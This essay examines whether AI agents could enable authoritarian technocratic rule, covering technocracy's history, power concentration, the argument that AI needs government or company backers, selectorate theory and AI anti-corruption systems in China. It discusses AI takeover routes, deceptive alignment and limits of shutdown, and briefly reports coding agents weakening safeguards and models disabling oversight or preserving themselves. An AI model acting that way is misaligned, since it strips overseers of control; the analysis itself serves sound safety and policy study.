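# Could artificial agents lead to authoritarian technocratic rule?

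## What authoritarian technocratic rule by means of AI would be

Authoritarian technocratic rule by means of artificial intelligence (AI) would be a form of government in which AI systems do much of the governing, the claim to authority rests on technical competence, and the public cannot remove the people or systems in charge. No state today fully fits this description, though many governments already use some of its elements. The idea combines three older ones that are easy to confuse.

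Technocracy is rule in which authority rests on technical expertise rather than election or consent. Rule is authoritarian when the governed cannot remove their rulers and the law does not effectively limit those rulers' power. An artificial agent, or AI agent, is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software or machines with little human direction, unlike a simple chatbot, which answers one question at a time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that take an assignment, such as finding out why a program crashes and repairing it, and then work alone for minutes or hours, operating other software and correcting their own attempts. In principle, agents could work on a benefits file or a list of suspects in the same way.

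### The idea of technocracy

William H. Smyth, a Californian engineer, coined the word "technocracy" in 1919 for a fairly democratic system in which the people would rule and scientists and engineers would serve them. The economist Thorstein Veblen also gave engineers a central role, but mostly dropped the idea that they would serve the people. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he sketched a "soviet of technicians" that would run industry in place of businessmen, though he thought it very far from politically possible.

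Howard Scott, an engineer without any formal higher education, turned technocracy into a popular movement. In 1932, at the bottom of the Great Depression, he and the Columbia University professor Walter Rautenstrauch formed a Committee on Technocracy, and for some months American newspapers covered the movement on their front pages. The committee split in January 1933, and Scott continued with his own organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, which wanted to abolish prices and money. Every citizen would receive an equal allotment of energy certificates, which nobody could save or give away, and engineers would balance the continent's production against its consumption. By 1938 the organisation was promising a society with "no place for Politics or Politicians".

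Scott's plan required a continuous inventory of all production and a record of what each individual consumed. No machine in 1933 could keep such records. The movement also preferred to control behaviour by design rather than by law. Its favourite illustration was a streetcar whose passengers insist on riding on the dangerous outer platform. Fines will not stop them, so the solution is to build streetcars without platforms. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024), a philosophical study of power and AI, describes a digital version in which software makes the unwanted act impossible, leaving nothing to punish. It calls this "technological management", a term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword.

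By the mid-1930s public interest in the technocrats was declining. Some historians attribute this to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The historian William Akin instead blames the technocrats for never working out a political theory of how their programme would come about. They kept out of party politics and had no army or treasury to back their plan. Soviet engineers with similar ideas fared much worse, because Joseph Stalin saw them as rivals. His government executed one of their leaders, Peter Palchinsky, in 1929 and put others on trial the next year.

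After the Second World War, critics of technocracy worried less about movements like Scott's than about a general drift toward it. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean the whole body of efficient methods in every field, from engineering to advertising to police work. He argued that once experts can show a politician the most efficient method, the politician has little left to decide. On this view, a society can slide into something like technocracy without any engineer wanting power. The argument is weakest where experts disagree, as they often do, and where people dispute which goals the methods should serve.

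In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished technical questions, about how to reach a given end, from practical ones, about which ends people should pursue together. He argued that only public discussion can settle practical questions. Technocratic thinking treats them as technical, and citizens gradually stop expecting a say in them. For example, how to shorten hospital waiting lists is largely a technical question, but whether to spend the money on hospitals or pensions is a practical one, even with faster computers.

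Algocracy is the most recent of these terms. The sociologist A. Aneesh coined it, and the philosopher John Danaher brought it into political philosophy in 2016 as a name for rule by algorithm, in which computer programs collect and weigh information about people and use it to make or steer decisions about them. Danaher was concerned about legitimacy, because even if an algorithm decides better than an official would, the people it affects may not understand its reasoning well enough to object. Algocracy is a matter of degree, and democracies have some of it. Lazar lists the allocation of visas, housing and welfare, and decisions about whom to hold before trial. The term describes how decisions are made but doesn't specify who controls the algorithm.

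### Why technocratic and authoritarian are separate properties

An independent central bank is technocratic. The Bank of England committee that sets interest rates consists largely of economists, who are unelected and chosen for their expertise. But it isn't authoritarian, because Parliament gave the committee its power by statute and can take it back the same way. A military junta is authoritarian but not technocratic. When Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, it pointed to alleged election fraud and made no claim to superior expertise.

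Authoritarian and technocratic rule can also go together. In 1973 the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell named the combination "bureaucratic authoritarianism", with Brazil after the 1964 coup as a leading example. Military officers governed there with civilian economists and planners, and shut trade unions and popular parties out of politics. But the economists kept their posts only as long as the generals allowed.

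A rough test for any government by experts is who can dismiss them. Parliament has that power over the Bank of England, and the army had it over Brazil's planners. With AI, the power belongs to whoever can switch the system off, retrain it or replace it, and the possible outcomes differ mainly in who that is.

### Three forms it could take

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs give a definition that is useful for identifying the worst versions of such rule. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the result becomes an entrenched order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Authoritarian rule need not be this entrenched, since many dictators fall.

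A president who loses an election could use AI to stay in power. In most countries, a president who refused to leave would need officers, prosecutors and clerks to keep obeying. AI agents that obey only the president's office could read protesters' messages, freeze their bank accounts and direct police drones, with no colonel in the chain of command who might refuse. Stead and Hobbs call this mechanism "unitary leadership". Heads of state have always needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them, and loyal AI systems could weaken or replace that coalition. Such rule is authoritarian from the start, but it is technocratic only if the president also appeals to the AI's competence, for instance by announcing that the system has analysed the vote and found it fraudulent.

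**A company or expert class could govern through AI it owns.** In one scenario, a government spends ten years moving its tax collection, hospital scheduling and electricity grid onto one company's AI models, while the civil servants who knew the old systems retire. Parliament then passes a law to regulate the company. The company replies that it cannot guarantee service under the new rules, and ministers withdraw them within a week. Elections go on as before. This starts as technocracy and becomes authoritarian once no vote or court can change the company's decisions.

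The company's leverage comes partly from compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on. A few firms control much of it. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's products made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Market share isn't the same as political power, because a government can still send police to a data centre. But it may hesitate to do so if it depends on the systems running there.

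In one form of authoritarian technocratic rule, AI systems would govern on their own account. *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) describes how this could happen without a machine uprising. People hand their decisions to an artificial superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best human minds in almost every field, because they come to think it infallible. Uyar compares this to the way nobody checks a pocket calculator's multiplication. In one scenario, the system runs health care for the whole world and has already wiped out several diseases. During a terrible pandemic, it calculates that sacrificing a small, specific part of the population would save millions. Uyar expects some of the people who have trusted it for years to accept the decision as a necessary evil and others to object, and calls the resulting order a "technocratic theocracy". The argument rests on an analogy with religion,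 not on observed behaviour. It also doesn't address whether people could still withdraw the system's authority. If they could, this would be technocracy, however unwise, but not authoritarian rule.

In practice, it could be hard to tell a ruler who uses AI from an AI that rules. Lazar draws the line at effective control. If the people who design or deploy a system control what it does, it is their tool, and they hold the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale they cannot control, then perhaps the system itself exercises power. A president who signs ten thousand machine-drafted orders a day may have lost effective control without noticing. Lazar thinks even chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users, but ruling takes far more power than that. He also measures power by how deeply it affects a person, how much of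 that person's life it covers and how many people it reaches, and a chatbot that refuses to draw a celebrity's face does not affect anyone very deeply.

### What agents can do in late 2026

All three pictures assume agents that can do an official's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) is one of the better measurements of how close agents are, because it covers real assignments inside the company rather than exam questions (summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI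 cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not reflect greater ability alone.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that such data contradict the forecasters. Many of them extrapolate from tests by METR, a nonprofit that rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares one extrapolation with the companies' internal records. By that extrapolation, the best models can complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, which works out to about twelve minutes. Naam is right that the gap is large, and 80% is still a poor success rate for a tax office. But the internal success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so the twelve-minute figure is unlikely to hold for long.

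Poor judgment is the more important weakness for government. METR's November update, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), found continued exponential progress on some tasks and weaker performance where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models were "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics or code because a computer can mark the answers, which it can't do for a pension reform. This is close to Habermas's old point, since AI improves fastest on technical questions and much of politics is not technical.

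An authoritarian government might tolerate unreliable AI agents because it often faces no consequences for a wrongful arrest, whereas an elected government has to answer for one in court and at the polls. It could therefore use agents for censorship even if they made too many mistakes for a democracy to use them in its welfare office.

Anyone ruling through AI would need alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or operators intend. Alignment remains imperfect even at the leading companies. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes also notes. Those intentions need not be good, so a perfectly aligned agent would carry out a tyrant's orders as faithfully as anyone else's. Better alignment therefore makes AI systems less likely to come to rule against everyone's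 wishes, but more useful to a person or company that wants to rule through them.

Agents also need compute, and somebody has to own the buildings, pay for the electricity and, if necessary, post guards. The backer of a system of AI-based control is a government or company whose force, legal authority, money or hardware the system depends on. Howard Scott never found a backer. Which backers would this kind of rule need, and could the public get them to withhold support if it saw the danger in time?

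## The argument that AI cannot rule without a government or a company behind it

One answer is that no AI system could rule unaided, so people could prevent such rule by getting its backers to refuse. In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ruling a country takes force, legal authority, money, compute and a public that mostly complies.
2. Software has none of these by itself.
3. Governments and companies hold them.
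4. An AI system can therefore rule only if a government or a company supports it.
5. Governments and companies can refuse that support, and a public that sees the danger can make them refuse.

Step 3 needs a correction, because the public itself decides whether to comply. If anything, this strengthens the argument, since people can stop obeying without first persuading the government or company behind the AI.

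### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, come close to the first four steps in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. People fear that AI will become more capable, gain power as a result, and then escape human control. Writers who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep very capable AI from gaining power, so they work on alignment instead. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather keep the system from gaining power, mostly with methods from ordinary engineering. One such method is "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. Another is a circuit breaker, which halts a program when it crosses a preset limit.

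They also expect organisations to be careful for selfish reasons. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. In a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Kapoor made nearly the same claim as step 4, arguing that even capable systems need choices by people and institutions before they have power in the real world.

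However, part of this argument is advice, which governments and companies can ignore. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two write that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The original essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy and safety, but it leaves a large gap in an argument about ruling, where force comes first on the list.

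*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses the same distinction as a formula, P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η). A system's effective power (P) depends on its cognitive capability (c), autonomy (a), resources (r), the authority people delegate to it (d), its links with other systems (k), and the institutions and controls around it (η). The paper does not specify F, so nobody can use the formula to calculate P, but it does show that increasing c alone may not increase P much. For example, a mediocre model that runs a power grid could have more power than a brilliant one that only takes exams.

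Even some very alarmed writers accept part of this argument. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that gains in intelligence may not always turn directly into power, but says such bottlenecks give no reason to expect AI to stop near the human level.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that Kapoor and Narayanan are looking at the wrong organisations. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools, but in a study the paper cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals. The paper argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that the ones that matter are the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. When the paper was written, the US Defense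 Department had just signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies. This is consistent with step 4, because these adopters are the backers the argument has in mind. But it makes step 5 look optimistic, because the backers could hand AI a lot of authority before anyone asks them not to.

### Who holds the resources

The table goes through the five resources. The speeds are rough estimates, and they assume that the holder actually wants to withdraw.

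| Resource | Who holds it | How they could withdraw it | How fast | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Soldiers, police, private guards | Refuse orders | Hours, if units act together | Armed drones and robots |
| Legal authority | Parliaments, courts, ministries | Repeal a law, cancel a delegation, strike down a decision | Days for an order, months for a statute | An official who signs whatever the system drafts |
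| Money | Treasuries, banks, investors, customers | Freeze accounts, cut budgets, stop buying | Hours for a freeze, up to a year for a budget | Money the system earns or steals |
| Compute | Cloud companies, chip makers, electricity suppliers | Revoke access, cut the power, stop chip deliveries | Minutes for one data centre, years for an embargo on new chips to bite | Capacity rented or stolen elsewhere |
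| Public compliance | The public | Strike, refuse taxes, disobey | Unpredictable | Surveillance, and machines that do the strikers' work |

Money and compute look like the easiest kinds of support to replace. Legal authority is harder because it exists only as long as other people accept it, and nobody can steal that acceptance like a password. But a minister who approves everything an AI system drafts lets it use the ministry's powers.

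The law could also give software some standing of its own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", a corporate form for AI agents. One worry is that this would give a misaligned agent resources it could not easily get otherwise. The paper replies that sophisticated misaligned agents would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, whereas the legal system can monitor an A-corp, confiscate its assets and dissolve it. A-corps would probably make it easier to take money away from an agent, but they would also make step 2 less true, because they would give agents a legal route to property that software lacks today.

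On the compute row, people usually say that somebody can just pull the plug. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a fallacy, which seems too strong. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that disconnecting a model on known hardware is often a practical and effective safeguard. It works when people notice the danger in time, can find the machines involved, and can stop them without causing something worse. If copies are running in several countries, the machines are harder to find and reach, and an order to one data centre won't stop the copies elsewhere.

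Dependence is the more ordinary problem. A government that has moved its hospitals and electricity grid onto one company's models, as in the earlier example, keeps its legal right to switch them off but loses much of its practical ability to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki judge a delegation by whether people can reverse it in practice, which requires fallback systems and staff who still know how to do the work. Step 5 therefore holds for backers that have kept a working alternative but is weaker for the rest, even if no one decided to become dependent.

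### Deliberate, negligent, coerced and deceived support

"Support" can also mean several things. It can be deliberate, as when a cabinet puts an AI system in charge of its police. All five steps apply to this case, because the cabinet knows it is giving support and could stop. Voters and courts also know whom to pressure.

Support is negligent when a backer supplies resources without checking what they are for. For example, a cloud company might rent thousands of chips to a customer it has never investigated. The AI system depends on the company, which could refuse to supply it, but someone first has to make the company check how its chips are being used. Public awareness could plausibly do the most good in such cases, since the company's only stake is the rent.

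A backer can also act under threat. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that governments nationalised factories or took control of them during major wars. In the worst-case scenario he explores, AI's military uses make AI companies part of the security state in peacetime too. A company under such an order could refuse only by accepting serious harm to itself, so a boycott of the company would be aimed at the wrong target. In the same scenario, AI companies could also coerce a whole country by denying it access to critical applications, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. In both cases step 4 holds, and step 5 depends on how much harm refusal would bring and whether others would share it.

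Deception is a more serious problem for the argument, because a backer cannot refuse to take part in something it doesn't know about. A system might behave well in tests and pursue other goals once it has enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Or an insider might have trained it to serve him secretly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internals and using AI to detect deception. They may be right, but stopping such a system would then depend on specialists finding the deception, and the public could help only indirectly, for instance by demanding funding for the search.

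### Support at the start and support for good

Step 4 could mean that an AI system needs backers to get started or that it needs them forever. Every current system needs them to get started, but it is much less certain that a system would always need them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of what permanent dependence would require.

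In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People receive a share x and the AI keeps 1 − x. A number θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it does not need them. Suppose the AI does not care about people. If it takes everything, it produces only the fraction θ of its full output, because nobody maintains its power stations. If it gives people enough to keep them working, it uses the remaining 1 − x at full productivity, so it gains from the deal if 1 − x is greater than θ.

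People also have a minimum they will accept, which Mohseni sets at being as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, a quarter of the resources is enough for that, assuming a quarter can also keep the workforce and its institutions going. A deal that benefits both sides then exists only while θ is below three-quarters. The AI's capability does not appear in this condition, so a far more capable AI that still needed people would still have to give them a share of the resources.

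When θ reaches 1, people's only leverage is the damage they could do if bargaining broke down. In the same example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's maximum output. Mohseni assumes that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable, because the same amount of damage becomes a smaller share of output.

The model doesn't show that θ will rise. Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that let the computing supply chain run without people. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, the dependence might never end. Chip production still relies on human engineers and technicians, so the argument is fairly well supported for now, but this doesn't mean that backers will have the same leverage later.

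It also matters when they refuse. Mohseni borrows a point from the theory of war, that a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so the other party may do better to act while it can. For a government, this would mean refusing before its agencies rely on the system, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see and the benefits are easiest to advertise.

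### Payment, persuasion and theft

A misaligned AI might act without a government or company behind it. It could pay people who don't know who they are working for, persuade others that its plans are in their interest, and steal some of the resources it cannot buy.

Philosophers have a general argument for why an AI might want to rule. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities. Power and resources help with a very wide range of goals, so an AGI with almost any goal has some reason to acquire them. Dominating humanity would also stop people from interfering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that this argument is credible, and they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They cite cases in which current models tried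 to disable oversight or preserve themselves, though it's uncertain how well a model's written reasoning reflects what it computes.

If this is right, step 4 is false as worded. Payment and persuasion require someone's agreement, but the system could rely on thousands of small suppliers instead of one backer, so a refusal by any one of them would not matter much. Theft requires nobody's agreement. The system would still depend on resources that other people hold, but it would not need a government or a company behind it.

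Sceptics question whether an AI would have the motive or the means to take power. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme amounts of power usually serve a goal no better than moderate amounts, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AGI. They add that more resources always help with an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure", unlike "have fun tonight". Another objection is that AGI may act on a jumble of habits from its training rather than consistently pursue a single goal. They answer that any system worth calling AGI could plan, and would therefore see that power is useful. These replies are decent, but they rely heavily on the assumption that the AGI is already far stronger than everyone else. The drawbacks would be much greater for an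 agent that had to acquire its first resources while banks and police were watching.

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that persuasion experiments tend to involve very small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do voluntarily. Persuading an officer to hand over a weapons system would be harder. But the prediction could be wrong, and an AI would not need superhuman skill if it only had to persuade people to do something harmless for money.

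*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers a more general reply. It grants that a superintelligence may be misaligned, greedy and stronger than people, but argues that it would trade with people rather than rob them if they could credibly punish theft. Where several such systems exist, people can also move from a predatory one to a rival, which limits how much any of them can take. Power and misalignment therefore need not end in disaster. But punishing theft requires institutions, most obviously the courts, police and banks in the table above. And in Mohseni's model, a peaceful bargain acceptable to both sides can still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

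Getting resources is also different from governing with them. An AI that stole a billion dollars would still not be a government. To collect taxes every year, it would need people to file returns, officials to pursue those who didn't, and courts to back the officials, all in public view. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a kind of solvent for human institutions, and the criticism applies to stories in which an AI goes from stealing resources to ruling with no steps in between. Theft is a more convincing route to sabotage than to technocratic rule. It could lead to rule if the AI used what it stole to win over an existing government, which would then be its backer, or if it had enough robots to enforce its orders, which is the end of dependence that Mohseni describes.

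### Takeover by the people who control AI

The argument is right, for now, that an AI system could hardly govern without the support of a government or a company. This offers only limited reassurance, because that government or company may itself want to rule.

Carvalho makes the point with an episode of the television series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems in return for Ohio and eventually gains supreme executive power. He suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers take for AI, could equally be the political and economic elite that AI will empower, and asks who will control those who control the AI. In his worst case, a country's output and military strength come from AI and robots instead of its population, so the elite no longer depends on everyone else and loses its reasons to pay for public schools or tolerate elections. He presents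 this as an unlikely extreme.

Mohseni's model also applies if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. The public then bargains with the people who control the AI, and the calculation above describes citizens and their government. Citizens have leverage as long as the ruler needs their work or they can do the ruler serious damage.

Nobody in government wants a misaligned AI to take over, and backers who learned that this was happening would have every reason to refuse to help, but when people use AI to seize power, the backers are the conspirators. Better alignment guards against a takeover by AI but also helps a would-be dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse easier. Besides alignment, they recommend good governance and AI control methods, which limit what a system can do even if its goals are bad.

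Still, the two dangers overlap. A president who seized power with AI would have to trust it with a great deal and could not easily have people check it, since most would oppose the plan. If the AI had goals of its own, he would have removed the people most able to stop it. *Control Inversion*, an essay featured in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), goes further and argues that superintelligent agents would absorb their makers' power instead of adding to it. A ruler who believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that states seeking more influence abroad will commission the most powerful systems, and that states not seeking it will lose ground to them. A government facing that competition may decide that holding back is riskier than going ahead.

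Public pressure on backers could therefore work well against a careless company but rather badly against a government that wants the power for itself, because such a government will not withhold its own support. The officials and soldiers who carry out its orders are best placed to stop it, as long as it still needs them.

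## How AI agents could replace the officials and soldiers a ruler depends on

A ruler needs officials and soldiers because one person cannot guard a palace, collect taxes and read the police reports. Secret policing takes an especially large staff. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) estimates that the Stasi, East Germany's political police, had around 90,000 staff and roughly 190,000 informants near the end of the regime, in a country of about 16 million. That is about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Any of these people might refuse an order, so a ruler has to give them reasons to obey.

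### Why supporters stay loyal

Selectorate theory is a well-known account of those reasons. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines two groups. The selectorate (of size S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (of size W) is the minimum number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In an autocracy it might be the officer corps or the members of the ruling party, and the winning coalition is often a small group of powerful people within it.

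Leaders buy support with public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, such as monopolies and kickbacks, which go only to the coalition that keeps them in power. Suppose a leader could spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country, or divide the money among the coalition. Members of a 10-person coalition would get $100 each and prefer the cash. Members of a 100-person coalition would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to a coalition of 50. Leaders with small coalitions therefore tend to govern badly for everyone else, even if they are no greedier than other leaders.

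The size of the selectorate affects loyalty. A challenger has to attract some of the leader's supporters, and he will promise them a great deal. But once in power, he needs only W supporters and can choose them from all S members of the selectorate. In the model, a supporter who defects therefore has a probability of W/S of keeping a place in the new coalition, while one who stays with a healthy, established leader is almost certain to keep his.

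Suppose a dictator needs 1,000 officers and officials and can draw them from a pool of 100,000. A defector's chance of a place under the challenger is 1,000/100,000, or 1%, so defecting is very risky. If the dictator instead depends on 50 engineers, and only 60 people in the country can do their job, the chance rises to 50/60, or 83%. Defecting is then much less risky, because the engineers know the challenger will need nearly all of them too.

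A simplified version of the model shows how much the dictator must spend on loyalty. Suppose he has $1 billion a year and pays only in private goods, and each of his 1,000 officers values all future years' pay, taken together, at four times a single year's pay. A challenger can offer the officers the whole budget in his first year, or $1 million each. After that he would pay the same as the current dictator, but a defector has only a 1% chance of receiving it. If the dictator pays each officer x dollars a year, staying is worth x + 4x, and defecting is worth 1,000,000 + 4 × 0.01 × x. An officer stays if x is at least about $202,000, so the dictator spends about $202 million a year on loyalty and keeps the rest.

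With 50 engineers, the challenger can offer $20 million each, and the engineers have an 83% chance of keeping their places. By the same calculation, the dictator must pay each engineer $12 million, or $600 million in total. Replacing 1,000 ordinary supporters with 50 indispensable ones triples his costs.

The original model gives every member of the selectorate equal weight and every coalition member an equal reward, but one general with a tank division near the capital matters more than twenty provincial governors. It also assumes that supporters don't know how much the challenger will like them until he is in office, although his close relatives already know. In the simplified version above, the dictator can only pay people, while real dictators also threaten them and their families. Engineers who can disable a surveillance system may also have no way to install a new ruler. The 83% is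 therefore better read as a measure of how hard the engineers are to replace than as a forecast that they will rebel.

### How soldiers decide whether to obey

Supporters also have to work out what everyone else will do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues from a study of coups in Ghana that a coup is a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid shooting at each other, so they join a coup if they expect it to succeed and otherwise stay in barracks or defend the government. Their choices then make the expected outcome happen. Plotters rush to seize the radio station because a confident broadcast gives every officer the same reason to think that the others will go along.

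In an invented example, joining a successful coup is worth 10 to a colonel and joining a failed one is worth −50. Staying loyal is worth −10 if the coup succeeds and 0 if it fails. He should join only if he thinks the coup's chance of success is above 5/7, or about 71%. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 60% to 80% will therefore make him switch sides, even though his opinion of the president hasn't changed.

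The fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines shows both kinds of reasoning. In February 1986, after Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent presidential election, his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, broke with him and barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila. Cardinal Jaime Sin asked people over a Catholic radio station to protect them, and huge crowds filled the avenue between the camps. Marine tanks stopped in front of the crowd. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had artillery within easy range of the rebels, and when his superiors ordered him to fire, he kept replying that he was still positioning the guns. Helicopter crews ordered to attack them landed in the rebels' camp and joined them. Marcos fled the country on 25 February.

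Marcos was also seriously ill. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) argue that illness weakens loyalty because a dying leader cannot promise future rewards. They cite Marcos and the Shah of Iran, who fell in 1979, as chronically ill rulers whose supporters stood aside. In their model, if the leader has a probability h of surviving to the next period, a loyal supporter's chance of keeping his place falls from 1 to h + (1 − h) × W/S. For the 1,000 officers above, if the leader has a 50% chance of surviving, each officer's chance of keeping his place falls to about 50%, and the price of his loyalty rises from $202,000 to about $336,000. A crowd could therefore succeed against Marcos partly because his soldiers had less to gain from stopping it.

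### The loyalty-competence trade-off

Able subordinates are useful to a dictator but are also the most capable of overthrowing him. A general who wins wars, for example, earns the admiration of his troops. Dictators have therefore often preferred loyal but mediocre people, whom the philosopher Hannah Arendt called "crackpots and fools", and this has led to poor decisions and badly handled crises. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

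Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that AI offers autocrats two ways to deal with the risk that subordinates will plot against them. According to Gunitsky's summary in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), a ruler can use AI to monitor subordinates more closely or to replace them. Monitoring would let the ruler appoint able people and catch them if they plotted, while replacement would leave no subordinates who could plot.

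### Monitoring officials

China has the best-documented example of AI monitoring officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies developed a system called Zero Trust, which could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a cousin's bid for a government contract. The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, according to *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen 2019, *South China Morning Post*). Several local governments then switched it off. Gunitsky suggests they probably did so because it was too good at catching bureaucrats.

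That reading is reasonable, but Chen's report makes the system look weaker from the start. To avoid provoking powerful officials, its developers ran it in only 30 fairly poor and isolated counties and cities, about 1% of the country's area. It was bad at explaining its conclusions, so people had to check them. Officials were unwilling to hand over the data it needed until someone pressured them, and some objected that no law gave a computer the right to see it. Most of the people it caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

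Selectorate theory offers another possible explanation for the leniency. Kickbacks are one of the private goods a ruler uses to reward supporters, so a machine that stopped all corruption would also take away part of their reward. A ruler may gain more from knowing who is corrupt than from ending corruption, because he can then punish whoever becomes inconvenient. Chen's sources instead said that early warnings were meant to save officials from worse mistakes. The report doesn't contain enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

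This kind of monitoring continued after Zero Trust's troubles. *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to catch corrupt officials"), a commentary by 马江博说趋势 (2026), describes a much larger system in Zhejiang province, which started in 2021 and expanded the next year under the guidance of the party's central discipline commission. It connects 153 government systems and runs more than 2,900 models. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red alerts. Investigators had confirmed 73% of them, and 59,000 of the alerts had become leads for further inquiry. In the city of Ningbo, a model compared records from two departments that each looked normal separately, and found that a village official was drawing a government subsidy from one while claiming unemployment benefit from the other.

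Zhu (2026), in *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding*, reports that in February 2026 the central government required wide use of AI in public tenders by the end of the year. The guidelines include using AI to supervise the decisions of the committees that review bids, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. Some local officials switched off Zero Trust, but officials may find it harder to switch off systems that the central government backs in this way.

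Systems that detect fraud from traces in bank accounts may not detect plotters, because a colonel who has stopped believing in the president may leave no such traces. Some Chinese systems monitor more than money. *科技赋能政治监督* (2026), an article in the party's discipline newspaper, 中国纪检监察报, describes one city's system for monitoring the "political ecology" of party committees, a party term for the state of political conduct and discipline in an organisation. The system uses more than 57,000 items of data from 27 bodies to calculate an index for each committee and issue warnings graded by risk. Such an index can only reflect its designers' idea of good conduct. Cowhig (2026) likewise argues in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* that the results of anti-corruption systems depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal.

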